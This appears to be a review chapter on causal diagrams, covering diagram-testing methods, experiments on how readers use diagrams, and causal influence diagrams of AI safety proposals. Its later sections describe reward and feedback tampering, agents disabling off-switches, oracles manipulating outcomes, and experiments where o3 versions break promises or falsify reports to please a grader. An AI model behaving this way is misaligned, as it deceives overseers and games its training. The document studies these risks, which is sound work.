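A list of failed tests doesn't show which failures matter to a particular study, and some doubtful assumptions have no test. In *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020) describe a method that starts from the study's question. It takes the team's diagram as the root and generates "branch" diagrams from it. A branch must differ from the root, contain no loops, and change either the minimal adjustment set or the number of causal paths from the exposure to the outcome. The team must justify treating each branch as negligible.

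The four-arrow diabetes diagram shows how demanding this is. Five pairs of variables have no arrow between them, not counting education and the participant's diabetes, whose relationship is the question. Adding an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one in any of these pairs would open a non-causal path and change the adjustment set. Davey Smith's objection concerned two of the five pairs. A team using DAGWOOD would have had to consider both before publishing, although the method couldn't have shown them how a mother's glucose affects her child.

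The method also works when implied independences don't help. Even a diagram with every arrow drawn has a branch in which an unmeasured factor causes both the exposure and the outcome. The software's manual, R Documentation's *DAGs with Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, has a category for variables the analyst knows about but left out. Seven of the 19 teams in Watson and colleagues' review of surgical studies would have had at least one variable to put in that category.

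### Diagrams drawn by algorithms and language models

Researchers can use an algorithm to build a diagram from the data instead of testing one drawn by an expert. *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) compared the two approaches using records of Danish men from 1953 to 2017. Two experts drew diagrams from theory and earlier studies. The algorithm searched for variables that stayed related whichever other variables it held fixed, and used the order of events to help set the direction of the arrows.

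The algorithm found some of the experts' arrows, and did best on those the experts were most confident about. It also proposed arrows they hadn't drawn, most of which seemed plausible on review. This is encouraging, but people can usually think of a reason for an arrow once they see it. In a stricter check, experts would judge the algorithm's arrows mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which.

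Algorithms also require judgement from the person using them. Gururaghavendran and Murray (2024), in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference*, studied what happens when novices use them. The algorithms partly reproduced the experts' findings, but the results depended on which algorithm and settings the user chose. The experts' diagram gave the best estimate of the true effect, though a single case study can't establish that experts' diagrams are usually better. In Eulig and colleagues' experiments on the immune-cell data, diagrams from two of three algorithms were not significantly better than their scrambled copies.

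Combining tests with expertise may work better than either alone. In *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, Ankan and Textor (2025) use tests to find pairs of variables that seem to need an arrow or to have an unnecessary one, then ask an expert which way any new arrow should point. In their simulations, this began to outperform purely data-driven methods once the expert was right at least two-thirds of the time, which is only modestly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time.

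Ankan and Textor also built a working version in which a language model replaces the expert. Language models could save a lot of time on large diagrams, but *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* lists hallucinations, inconsistency and bias among their weaknesses in this role. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) notes that the models are more accurate on smaller diagrams, and suggests asking the model again after each decision about an arrow, when less of the diagram remains uncertain.

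The two-in-three figure is a rough standard for judging a language model in this role, although it comes from simulations and could differ for real data. The choice of test diagrams would matter, because a model has probably read about the immune-cell diagram many times, and a high score on it might show only that the model remembers the published answer.

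## What readers do with causal diagrams

Even a correct diagram is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Tennant and colleagues miscounted the nodes or arrows in 39% of the diagrams they surveyed, but that doesn't show how well people use diagrams to make decisions. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this, mostly by giving members of the public an everyday problem, with or without a diagram, and checking which option they choose.

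### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,718 American adults advised Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight. She could go for a 30-minute walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid hanging out with friends or watch less television. A third of the participants saw only the question, a third also read a short text about what affects weight, and the rest saw the question with the same information as a causal diagram.

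The intended answer was the healthy diet, because it affects weight most directly. Extra information, whether text or a diagram, made people less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the healthy diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram.

The second experiment used a less familiar topic. Bob has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes, and he is about to meet his friends for hamburgers. The best option was to order a salad and suggest a bike ride, which covers both diet and exercise. This time the diagram helped people who didn't have diabetes themselves. Later experiments repeated both questions and added another about diabetes:

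| Question | Participants | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight | General public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Jane's weight, repeated | General public | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Bob's dinner | Without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's dinner, repeated | Without diabetes | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's dinner | With type 2 diabetes | 8 of 13 | 5 of 10 |
| Preventing diabetes | Without diabetes | 68.9% | 74.7% |
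| Preventing diabetes | With type 2 diabetes | 7 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

Confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy. With the diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question, and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the question about Bob's dinner among people without diabetes.

The first four rows of the table are well supported, since the samples were large and both results held up when repeated. The evidence in the rows for people with diabetes is much weaker. Zheng and colleagues write in the abstract that people with experience of diabetes "do worse" with causal information. But if one more person in the group of ten had chosen the salad and bike ride, the difference in the second experiment would have almost disappeared. The drop in the last row is statistically significant, but it is based on 13 people, and Zheng and colleagues call that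 analysis exploratory.

This matters because those two rows are the only ones that compare experienced and inexperienced people on the same question. The weight and dinner questions differ in more than familiarity, including how complicated their diagrams were. On a question about retirement savings, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 58.0% when people received a text or diagram, whether or not they had ever made choices about a retirement plan. This also counts against personal experience as the explanation.

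The participants could read the diagrams. When the problem concerned an invented factory with three switches, 92.0% of those who saw a diagram worked out which switches to turn on. But they found it hard to combine a diagram with what they already believed.

### Simple diagrams and complex ones

The weight diagram also contained causes that Jane didn't need to consider. The share of people who advised her to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% without the diagram to 4.4% with it, probably because the diagram included an indirect social cause of weight gain. *It's Complicated* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2021) therefore tested whether removing the irrelevant causes would help.

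In one experiment, 263 people answered several questions about weight. One group saw a large diagram adapted from a British government map of the causes of obesity. Another saw only the part of that diagram needed to find the intended answer to each question. On the three main questions, average accuracy was 84.1% with the small diagrams, 68.1% with the large one, and 68.3% with no diagram. The large diagram did not improve accuracy, even though it contained everything people needed to find the intended answers.

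In a second experiment, with 253 people, Kleinberg and Marsh kept the large diagram but coloured the relevant part orange. Accuracy was 75.7% with the highlighting, 61.5% with the plain large diagram and 65.4% with no diagram. The gain over the plain diagram was clear, but the gain over no diagram could have been due to chance.

These results support using simple diagrams, but the researchers knew the intended answer before they decided what to remove. A fourth question shows how a small diagram can mislead. Daniel wants to lose weight, and his options include adding vegetables to his weekend cooking and fast-forwarding through television commercials. Without a diagram, 96% of people chose the vegetables. With the small diagram, which showed a chain from food advertisements through diet to weight, only 44% chose the vegetables and 55% chose fast-forwarding. With the large diagram, 85% still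 chose the vegetables.

Changing his diet is the safer choice for Daniel, because skipping the commercials helps only if it changes what he eats. The small diagram contained no false arrows, but it made a remote cause look more important than it was. Whoever simplifies a diagram strongly influences what its readers will consider.

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, extended the work to 12 topics, including personal finance and social issues. The paper's first experiment appears to be the 2021 one, with the same 263 participants, so it isn't a separate confirmation. In the later experiments, small diagrams led to better decisions on the wider range of topics too, and including even a little irrelevant information made them less useful. When participants could choose how much information to see, those who wanted the most complex version did worse, as did those who thought they needed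 none.

Each extra variable seems to reduce readers' accuracy only modestly. In *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg gave 598 people diagrams with between two and 11 variables. Accuracy fell gradually from 76% with the smallest diagrams to 70% with the largest, with no sudden drop at any size. Everyone saw a diagram, so the experiment can't show whether an 11-variable diagram is better or worse than no diagram. For comparison, the median diagram in the survey of health research had 12 variables.

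In their second experiment, with 797 people, some of the diagrams included a feedback loop. In one, staying focused improves time management, which makes it easier to stay focused. Surprisingly, accuracy was higher with a loop (74%) than without one (69%). Korshakova and colleagues suggest that loops encourage people to think about the whole system. But the loop was always attached to the goal in the question, so it may just have drawn attention to the right part of the diagram. Either way, readers of a DAG can't get this help, because DAGs have no loops.

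Korshakova and colleagues also looked at 234 papers (coincidentally the same number as in the health survey) from five AI conferences between 2000 and 2022, all about algorithms that build causal diagrams from data. Most measured how accurately the algorithm recovered the true arrows, and none tested whether a person could use the result. An algorithm that finds more true arrows scores better on the usual measures, but it also produces a larger diagram, which people may find harder to use.

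### Why prior knowledge gets in the way

Zheng and colleagues found little evidence that the drop on familiar topics happens because people who think they know the answer ignore the diagram. People with relevant experience spent about as long on the page as people without it, and if they had ignored the diagram, they should have done as well as the group that never saw one, rather than worse.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people four questions each about health and money, and had them explain their choices in writing. Each question came with a diagram, a text or no extra information, chosen at random. Accuracy was 61.6% with no extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

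In their explanations, people usually went beyond the diagram and considered side effects, how hard each option would be to carry out, and their own preferences. In one question, the intended answer was that a man at risk of diabetes should take medication for his high blood pressure, but one participant preferred exercise because "we're overmedicating people". Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect disagreement about what the man should do rather than a failure to understand the diagram.

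Among people who received no information, those who mentioned prior knowledge, experience or practicality were more likely to answer correctly. Among people who saw a diagram, mentioning these things did not predict a correct answer. The diagram seems to have disrupted a useful way of thinking without providing a better one.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues suggest that the hardest case is a partial match, where new information agrees with some of a person's beliefs and conflicts with others. That would make sense, because someone who agrees completely has nothing to reconcile, and someone who disagrees completely can ignore the information. However, partial matches predicted worse answers only for people who read the text. For people who saw a diagram, the only significant predictor was relying entirely on the information provided, which went with better answers. The study was exploratory,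 and one researcher sorted all the written answers into categories, so this explanation needs another test.

People's opinions of their own knowledge also seem to matter. In Zheng and colleagues' last experiment, people with more experience of a topic rated their knowledge more highly, but these ratings predicted their quiz scores poorly. Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, studied decisions about managing type 2 diabetes. People who knew more made better decisions, but people who thought they knew more made worse ones. Simpler diagrams helped regardless of what people knew beforehand. So "familiarity" probably combines two things with opposite effects, actual and perceived knowledge, which the earlier experiments couldn't fully separate.

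### Building a diagram with software

The results are much more favourable when people build a diagram themselves and software does the calculations. The software in these studies uses Bayesian networks, which are causal diagrams with probabilities attached to each variable.

Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, give an example with two independent causes of a delay. There is a 40% chance of traffic, which on its own causes a delay 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of rain, which on its own causes one 60% of the time. Nothing else causes delays. If someone is late, the chance that there was traffic rises from 40% to about 57%. Suppose we then learn that it rained. With rain and traffic together, a delay fails to happen only 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of the time, so the chance of traffic becomes

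(0.4 × 0.96) / (0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.6)

which is about 52%. The rain partly accounts for the delay, so traffic becomes less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away. The delay is a collider, and the calculation is the same kind of reasoning that trips people up in the birth-weight paradox.

Cruz and colleagues had 59 people work alone on three difficult problems of this sort. One group had 3.5 hours of training in the software. The other had 1.5 hours of general training in reasoning about probability, and wrote their answers in a blank document. On the questions the problems explicitly asked, the software group earned 48% of the available marks and the other group earned 20%. When marks for explaining their reasoning were included, the scores were 48% and 32%.

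This is a large difference, and it shows that people without a technical background can learn to use such a tool in an afternoon. The groups also differed in how long they trained and what they learned, so the diagram may not account for the whole difference. The difference was largest on the explicit questions, probably because the software did the arithmetic.

A related experiment needed even less training. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested a team version of the same software, developed with funding from the US intelligence community. After two hours of compulsory training, teams worked on three problems over five weeks, while people in a control group worked alone with ordinary office software. On the first problem, the teams averaged 7.4 points out of 13, and the individuals averaged 3.5. Across the three problems, the teams' lead ranged from 1.4 to 2.2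 standard deviations of the individuals' scores.

Much of that lead could come from teamwork. About five members of each team were active in a typical week, and the team could submit its best member's report. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five reports will score on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, even if nobody draws a diagram. Teams can't always identify their best report, but they can also combine several. Korb and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their teams with teams using ordinary software. Also, 29% of the people assigned to teams dropped out during training, compared with 12% of the control group, so the remaining team members may have been unusually able or motivated.

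These studies don't contradict the experiments on everyday decisions, because their participants built the diagrams themselves. They had to decide which variables mattered, draw the arrows and enter the probabilities, and could then ask the software questions. Zheng and colleagues' participants looked at someone else's finished diagram. In a pilot with 108 people, more detailed instructions on how to read the diagrams made no difference to accuracy.

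### From everyday choices to safety arguments

These experiments are a poor basis for predicting that a diagram will lower a safety case reviewer's accuracy by nine percentage points. Unlike someone giving Jane advice about her weight, a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, usually has more than a few minutes, and can ask the developer questions. The researchers also chose the intended answers to the experiments in advance.

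Some of the difficulties are likely to carry over, though. Reviewers will bring strong beliefs about AI to a safety case, and the participants struggled most when they had beliefs of their own. A developer who shortens a large diagram to make it readable also has to decide which doubts to leave out, and a reviewer who sees only the short version could be misled as Daniel's advisers were.

The problems in the software studies are closer to a reviewer's work. One problem, about a cyberattack, required people to combine pieces of evidence that could be wrong for the same reason. Korb and colleagues compare this to repeating a medical test: a second positive result adds little if whatever made the first wrong would also make the second wrong. People find such evidence hard to combine even when they have exact figures. Two safety tests that a model could fool in the same way pose the same problem.

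Evidence is mixed on whether diagrams are easier to follow than prose. Zheng and colleagues compared the two on problems with invented subjects, where prior beliefs couldn't interfere. On a problem with several causes and effects, about robots that respond to coloured lights, 81.1% of people answered correctly with a diagram and 69.4% with text. On a simple causal chain, about aliens who plant thoughts in each other's minds, 70.2% answered correctly with a diagram and 78.6% with text. Diagrams may help most when there are many connections to keep track of, which would favour them for a long safety case, but this is a guess from two problems.

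Other research concerns people who draw arguments instead of reading them. Korb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a one-semester university course using argument maps (tree diagrams of an argument's logic) improved students' critical thinking by about 0.6 standard deviations at best, compared with other courses. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on legal evidence in which some participants drew a causal model and updated it after hearing each side. Their reasons for their judgements differed from those of people who only described the evidence, and they preferred simpler explanations. That preference could help a reviewer see the main line of an argument, or lead them to dismiss a complicated way a system could fail.

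None of these studies measured how well reviewers find mistakes in a safety argument. Researchers could test this directly by giving some reviewers a diagram of a safety case with a known flaw, giving others the same argument in prose, and counting how many in each group find the flaw.

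## Causal influence diagrams of AI safety frameworks

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to train or set up an advanced AI system to do what people want, but in separate papers that built on different concepts. Everitt and colleagues represented the most prominent proposals in 13 causal influence diagrams (CIDs), with squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its assumed goals.

### Two ways to learn what a person wants

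Nobody can write down a formula for a clean and comfortable house, so two of the proposals have the AI system learn from a person. In reward modelling, the person gives feedback on what a robot does, for example by rating it. A separate program, the reward model, learns from this feedback how much reward to give. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person and the robot work in the same house towards the same goal, but only the person knows the goal, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does.

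Everitt and colleagues note that the two are closely related if we treat the person's actions in CIRL as a kind of feedback. But the arrows differ:

| Arrow | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Person's preferences → reward | only through the feedback | direct |
| Person's feedback or actions → reward | direct | only through the state of the house |
| Person's feedback or actions → next state of the house | none | direct |

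In reward modelling, the feedback depends on what the robot has done so far, and later rewards depend on the feedback, so a path runs from the robot's action through the person's ratings to the robot's reward. If the robot sweeps dirt under the rug and the owner, who sees a clean floor, gives it a high rating, the reward model learns to reward sweeping dirt under the rug. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a later summary of this research, Everitt, Carey and colleagues call influencing the people who train a reward model "feedback tampering".

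The CIRL diagram has no arrow into the owner's preferences, and the reward depends directly on those preferences. The robot gains no reward by hiding the dirt, because the owner still wants a clean house.

However, this direct arrow is much harder to implement than to draw. No instrument measures the owner's preferences, and in CIRL the robot never sees its rewards, so it may still be unsure how well it did after the job is over. The robot also needs a correct theory of how people's actions follow from what they want, which the CIRL diagram represents with a single arrow from preferences to actions. If the owner leaves dishes in the sink because she is tired, a robot that assumes people always act on their preferences will conclude that she likes them there.

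Reward modelling is safe only if the robot can't easily fool the person giving feedback, and CIRL is safe only if the robot interprets the person correctly. A developer choosing between them can ask which condition is more likely to hold.

Both diagrams also leave things out. Everitt and colleagues omitted the reward model itself to keep the drawing simple, but they had to include the person's preferences, which are a common cause of all the feedback. Without them, the diagram would wrongly imply that pieces of feedback are related only through what the robot did. Epidemiologists likewise insist on drawing common causes that nobody has measured.

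### Reading incentives from the arrows

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of reasoning into formal tests. They define four things one might ask about a variable and prove which arrows make each possible, for diagrams with a single decision. Here are the answers for a cleaning robot that sees a room, acts once and gets a reward for the result:

| Question about the variable | Room before the action | Room after the action |
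|---|---|---|
| Would the robot benefit from knowing it before acting? (value of information) | yes | no |
| Would the robot's best action depend on it? (response incentive) | yes | no |
| Would the robot benefit from being able to set it? (value of control) | yes | yes |
| Can the robot gain reward by influencing it? (instrumental control incentive) | no | yes |

The last question has the simplest test. An instrumental control incentive is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. To test for a response incentive, one first erases the dotted arrows from any observations that add nothing useful to what the agent already knows, then looks for a directed path from the variable to the decision.

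One of the paper's examples is an invented university that uses an AI system to predict applicants' grades. The system receives each applicant's gender and high school. In the example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these.

According to the diagram, hiding gender from the system would change nothing, because gender doesn't help an accurate predictor. The problem is the path from race to high school to the prediction, which means the best predictor would predict a different grade for some applicants if their race had been different. Hiding the high school removes that path. But race would still have value of information, so if the university later added another variable that correlated with race, the system could use it to improve its predictions.

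The other example is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

For example, suppose a user clicks on 10% of neutral posts. They would click on 9% of inflammatory posts if their opinions stayed the same, but on 14% after the posts have made them angrier. A system rewarded for real clicks would choose the inflammatory posts, while one rewarded for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions would choose the neutral ones.

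If the 9% were 11%, the redesigned system would also choose the inflammatory posts, and the user would get angrier as a side effect. The redesign removed the system's incentive to change opinions, but the arrow from posts to opinions is still there. The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects, so *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis (Carey, 2024), includes another concept, the impact incentive, which covers both instrumental control and side effects.

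These tests are more informative when they find no path, because then no optimal agent has the incentive in any system that fits the diagram. A path shows only that some system that fits the diagram has the incentive, and the developer's own system might not. The tests also don't distinguish good influence from bad. The cleaning robot has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the floor, and people want it to have that influence.

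In one application that went beyond theory, Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt used CIDs to predict how different learning algorithms would react when people interrupt them. They predicted that algorithms that search for whatever behaviour scores best overall, taking every causal effect into account, would learn to disable their off-switch and hide what they plan to do. Q-learning, a common algorithm that updates as if it will always be free to take the best next action, would learn neither. Everitt and colleagues report that tests in small, very simple simulated worlds, which could have contradicted these predictions, confirmed them.

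### A question-answerer scored only when nobody reads the answer

An AI system that only answers questions can still change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a trusted system is rewarded for accurate predictions of share prices, and it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors sell, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives its full reward. The causal influence diagram has a path from the answer, through the world, to the reward.

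*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposed a way to remove this path for an oracle, meaning a question-answering AI. A random event called an erasure sometimes hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The oracle gets no credit for answers that people read, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. This is why the design is called a counterfactual oracle.

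Everitt and colleagues drew the counterfactual oracle as two copies of the world, one in which people read the oracle's answer and one in which they don't. The answer has an arrow into the first world, but only the second world has an arrow to the reward. No path runs from the answer to the reward through people's actions, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

When the researchers asked for comments online, one reader disagreed that the design fixes the incentive, because that claim assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer and that the scorer measures the right thing. The researchers agreed that their argument holds only under these assumptions.

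A worked example shows how much can depend on a small leak. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.70 on average. A manipulative answer, worded to make itself come true, scores 1.0 if someone reads it and acts on it, and 0.69 if nobody does. Let *p* be the chance that an answer which should have stayed hidden leaks. The manipulative answer then scores

0.69(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* = 0.69 + 0.31*p*

on average. With a 2% leak, that is 0.696, and honesty wins. With a 5% leak, it is 0.706, and manipulation wins. The two are equal when *p* is 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2%.

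The 0.01 in that fraction is what the oracle loses by manipulating when nobody reads the answer. If it lost 0.10, the leak would have to reach 25% before the oracle gained from manipulation. If it lost 0.001, a leak of 0.3% would be enough. An oracle that writes in ordinary prose might lose that little by making the honest prediction but wording it persuasively. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with wide freedom over its phrasing could produce self-fulfilling prophecies this way. A developer could reduce that freedom by allowing only a few possible answers, such as "buy" or "sell".

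Drawing the leak as an arrow doesn't show whether the design is safe either. The path from answer to reward reappears whether the leak is 2% or 5%, although the oracle is better off being honest at 2%. The developer also needs estimates the diagram doesn't contain, of how large the leak is and how much the oracle loses by manipulating.

According to the 2017 proposal, a leak can occur even if nobody looks at the hidden answer. Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, and its owner asks a second oracle the same question and reads the reply. The first oracle is then scored in a world where people have read a prediction. If the oracle accounts for this, it no longer predicts what would happen without any oracle's influence. Several companies that each run their own counterfactual oracle would have the same problem unless they coordinated their erasures.

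In an online discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, critics argued that the design only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to build a scorer that a very capable AI can't tamper with. They also said the oracle's objective must cover only the current question. If it also covers the performance of later copies, the oracle may use the answers people read to help those copies. Defenders replied that the scorer could be extremely simple, for instance by calculating the distance between the prediction and the recorded outcome, which would leave little to tamper with. They added that random erasure helps because the oracle can't predict which answers will count, so the questions it learns from resemble the ones people actually use.

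Safety also makes the oracle less useful. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle's answer is informative only if someone actually tests the treatment when an erasure hides that answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. Nobody then has to hide real answers, but the developer has to trust that model.

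### What the boxes hide

Another reader doubted that CIDs were much use. This reader wrote that the functions inside the boxes usually contain far more information about an AI system than the connections between them, and that if people have to keep going back to the text to understand a diagram, perhaps they should just use the text. The researchers replied that they didn't consider CIDs the only diagram worth drawing. One of them added that CIDs have exact rules for what an arrow means, while diagrams of information flow appeared to have none.

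In the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the basic diagram of a robot learning from rewards to clean a room has a single node for the state of the world, which also covers the computer that calculates the reward. A later diagram gives the reward function its own node and shows a path that the basic diagram leaves out, from the robot's action, through the reward function, to the reward. The robot could increase its reward by tampering with the function instead of cleaning the room.

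Both diagrams can be true of the same robot, but the first has a node so broad that a reader can't see the danger, as with the super-nodes in health research. Somebody had to think of tampering before splitting the node. Once split, the diagram also helps to explain a solution in which the robot judges every future it imagines by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function.

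The diagram of debate has a similar gap. In debate, two AI systems answer a person's question and argue against each other, and whichever convinces the person gets the reward. The diagram has nodes for the question, each statement, the person's judgement and the two rewards, but none for the correct answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the winning answer may be wrong, but they think a well-motivated opponent gives the person a powerful way to find flaws in it. Whether that is true depends on how good people are at judging such arguments, which the arrows don't show.

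The same reader objected that the researchers had divided the proposals into boxes in different ways, so the diagrams were not comparable. The reader gave the example of CIRL versus iterated distillation and amplification. In the latter, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has weaker AI systems answer those, and combines the results. A stronger system then learns to give the combined answer by itself. The diagram for this method shows these training steps in some detail, while the CIRL diagram shows almost no training detail.

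The researchers answered that the proposals themselves differ in this way. CIRL is essentially the idea that the system somehow infers people's preferences from their actions, whereas the other proposal specifies what to train on. They added that one notices this when drawing the diagrams. The reply is fair, but a vague proposal's diagram has fewer arrows for critics to object to, so the proposal can look safer than a detailed one simply because its inventors haven't yet decided how the hard part will work.

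### Whether a trained model pursues its reward

The most serious objection was to the diamond, which rests on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that a trained system still acts as if it were pursuing its training reward. A commenter replied that this usually isn't true, because the goal one would infer from a trained agent's behaviour often differs from the one it was trained on. The researchers accepted the point and said they should probably weaken the claim.

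Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Tom Everitt, have since expressed the objection in CIDs in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They use one diagram for the real environment and another for what the agent believes about it, and they don't assume the agent wants what training rewarded.

One of their examples is an AI system that learns to report whether code is correct. Engineers label the training examples, all correctly. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or what an engineer would say about it. Both goals produce the same answers throughout training. The answers differ only when the system is later given code with a flaw too subtle for an engineer to notice.

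Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor any system over others that do equally well in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as it would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator.

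The title is a little stronger than the main theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how often dishonesty will occur. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the system's behaviour, so methods that examine what happens inside the system might do better.

Experiments are needed to find out how far real models pursue their reward. A model that pursues a high score and one that pursues what its developers intend behave the same way as long as the score rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. They describe this work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and give the details in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive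 Belief Updates*.

Their method has four steps:

1. Write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer prefers the opposite. For example, the grader likes single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership likes double ones.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
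4. Give both copies the same tasks, and subtract the rate of single quotation marks in the second copy from the rate in the first. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, the model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing and tried to please them. The documents also never describe AI models following the preference, because the model could have copied that behaviour.

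Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that the models hadn't just become better at following whatever the documents described.

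They then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
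| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents gave the company's leadership the opposite preference from the grader's. So the late version usually kept its promise when it thought honesty would score well, and usually broke it when it thought the company wanted honesty but the grader didn't. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

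The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. Compared with the unmodified model, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

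These results partly support the use of the diamond. In the 2021 paper's terms, the experiment tests whether a model responds to what the grader rewards, and the late version of o3 clearly did. A CID with "reward" in the diamond would predict that version's behaviour in the promise task quite well. It would predict the early version's behaviour much less well, even though both versions come from the same training run and would have the same diagram. A developer therefore has to measure how well the diamond describes a particular model.

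The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the models lacked the safety training a released product would have. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that the method will keep working, since more capable models may notice that a belief was implanted. The experiment also doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks, but a diagram with a single diamond labelled "reward" can't distinguish them.

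### Where the theory helps a developer

Carey's thesis ends with a mixed assessment of incentive models, which he helped to develop as a co-author of the 2021 paper. He considers them a success at organising AI safety research. For instance, worries about systems that manipulate users' preferences and systems that interfere with their own training data turn out to share a structure, because in both cases the system has an instrumental control incentive on something it ought to leave alone.

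Practical use has been rarer. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, a developer needs to know either how the system represents the manipulation or how the users' preferences would have changed without it. Most advanced AI systems don't contain an explicit causal model to inspect, and data on users can be expensive. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt offers some hope, because it implies that an agent which copes with every possible change to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey points out that real systems don't cope with every change, and that whatever they have learned may be spread over millions of weights. A redesigned system might also perform worse than the original, which would discourage developers from using it.

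The most important limitation for safety, as in the oracle example, is that the tests detect whether an incentive can be present but don't measure its strength. Carey ran into this when studying shutdown. He proved that a person in charge of an AI system is safe from harm if the system is obedient and cautious and the person is vigilant. But whether a system is obedient enough depends on exactly how it reacts to an instruction, and an arrow from the instruction to the action shows only that it may react somehow. He therefore recommends starting with a specific safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and looking for applications later.

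The strength of an incentive is also difficult to measure in principle. To find out how much the recommender gains by changing opinions, a researcher would need to know how often a user would click on neutral posts while holding the opinions that inflammatory posts would have given them. No user is ever in that situation, so researchers must either add assumptions that the data can't confirm or choose a different definition of incentive strength.

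Some recent work follows Carey's advice to start from a problem. *MONA* (2025) addresses AI systems that earn reward through multi-step plans their developers wouldn't approve of. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can pay off much later, so the system has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that action. The paper applies the path test from 2021 to diagrams of both methods and proves that the MONA system has no incentive to control the later states and rewards. The path through the current approval remains, so the system could still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

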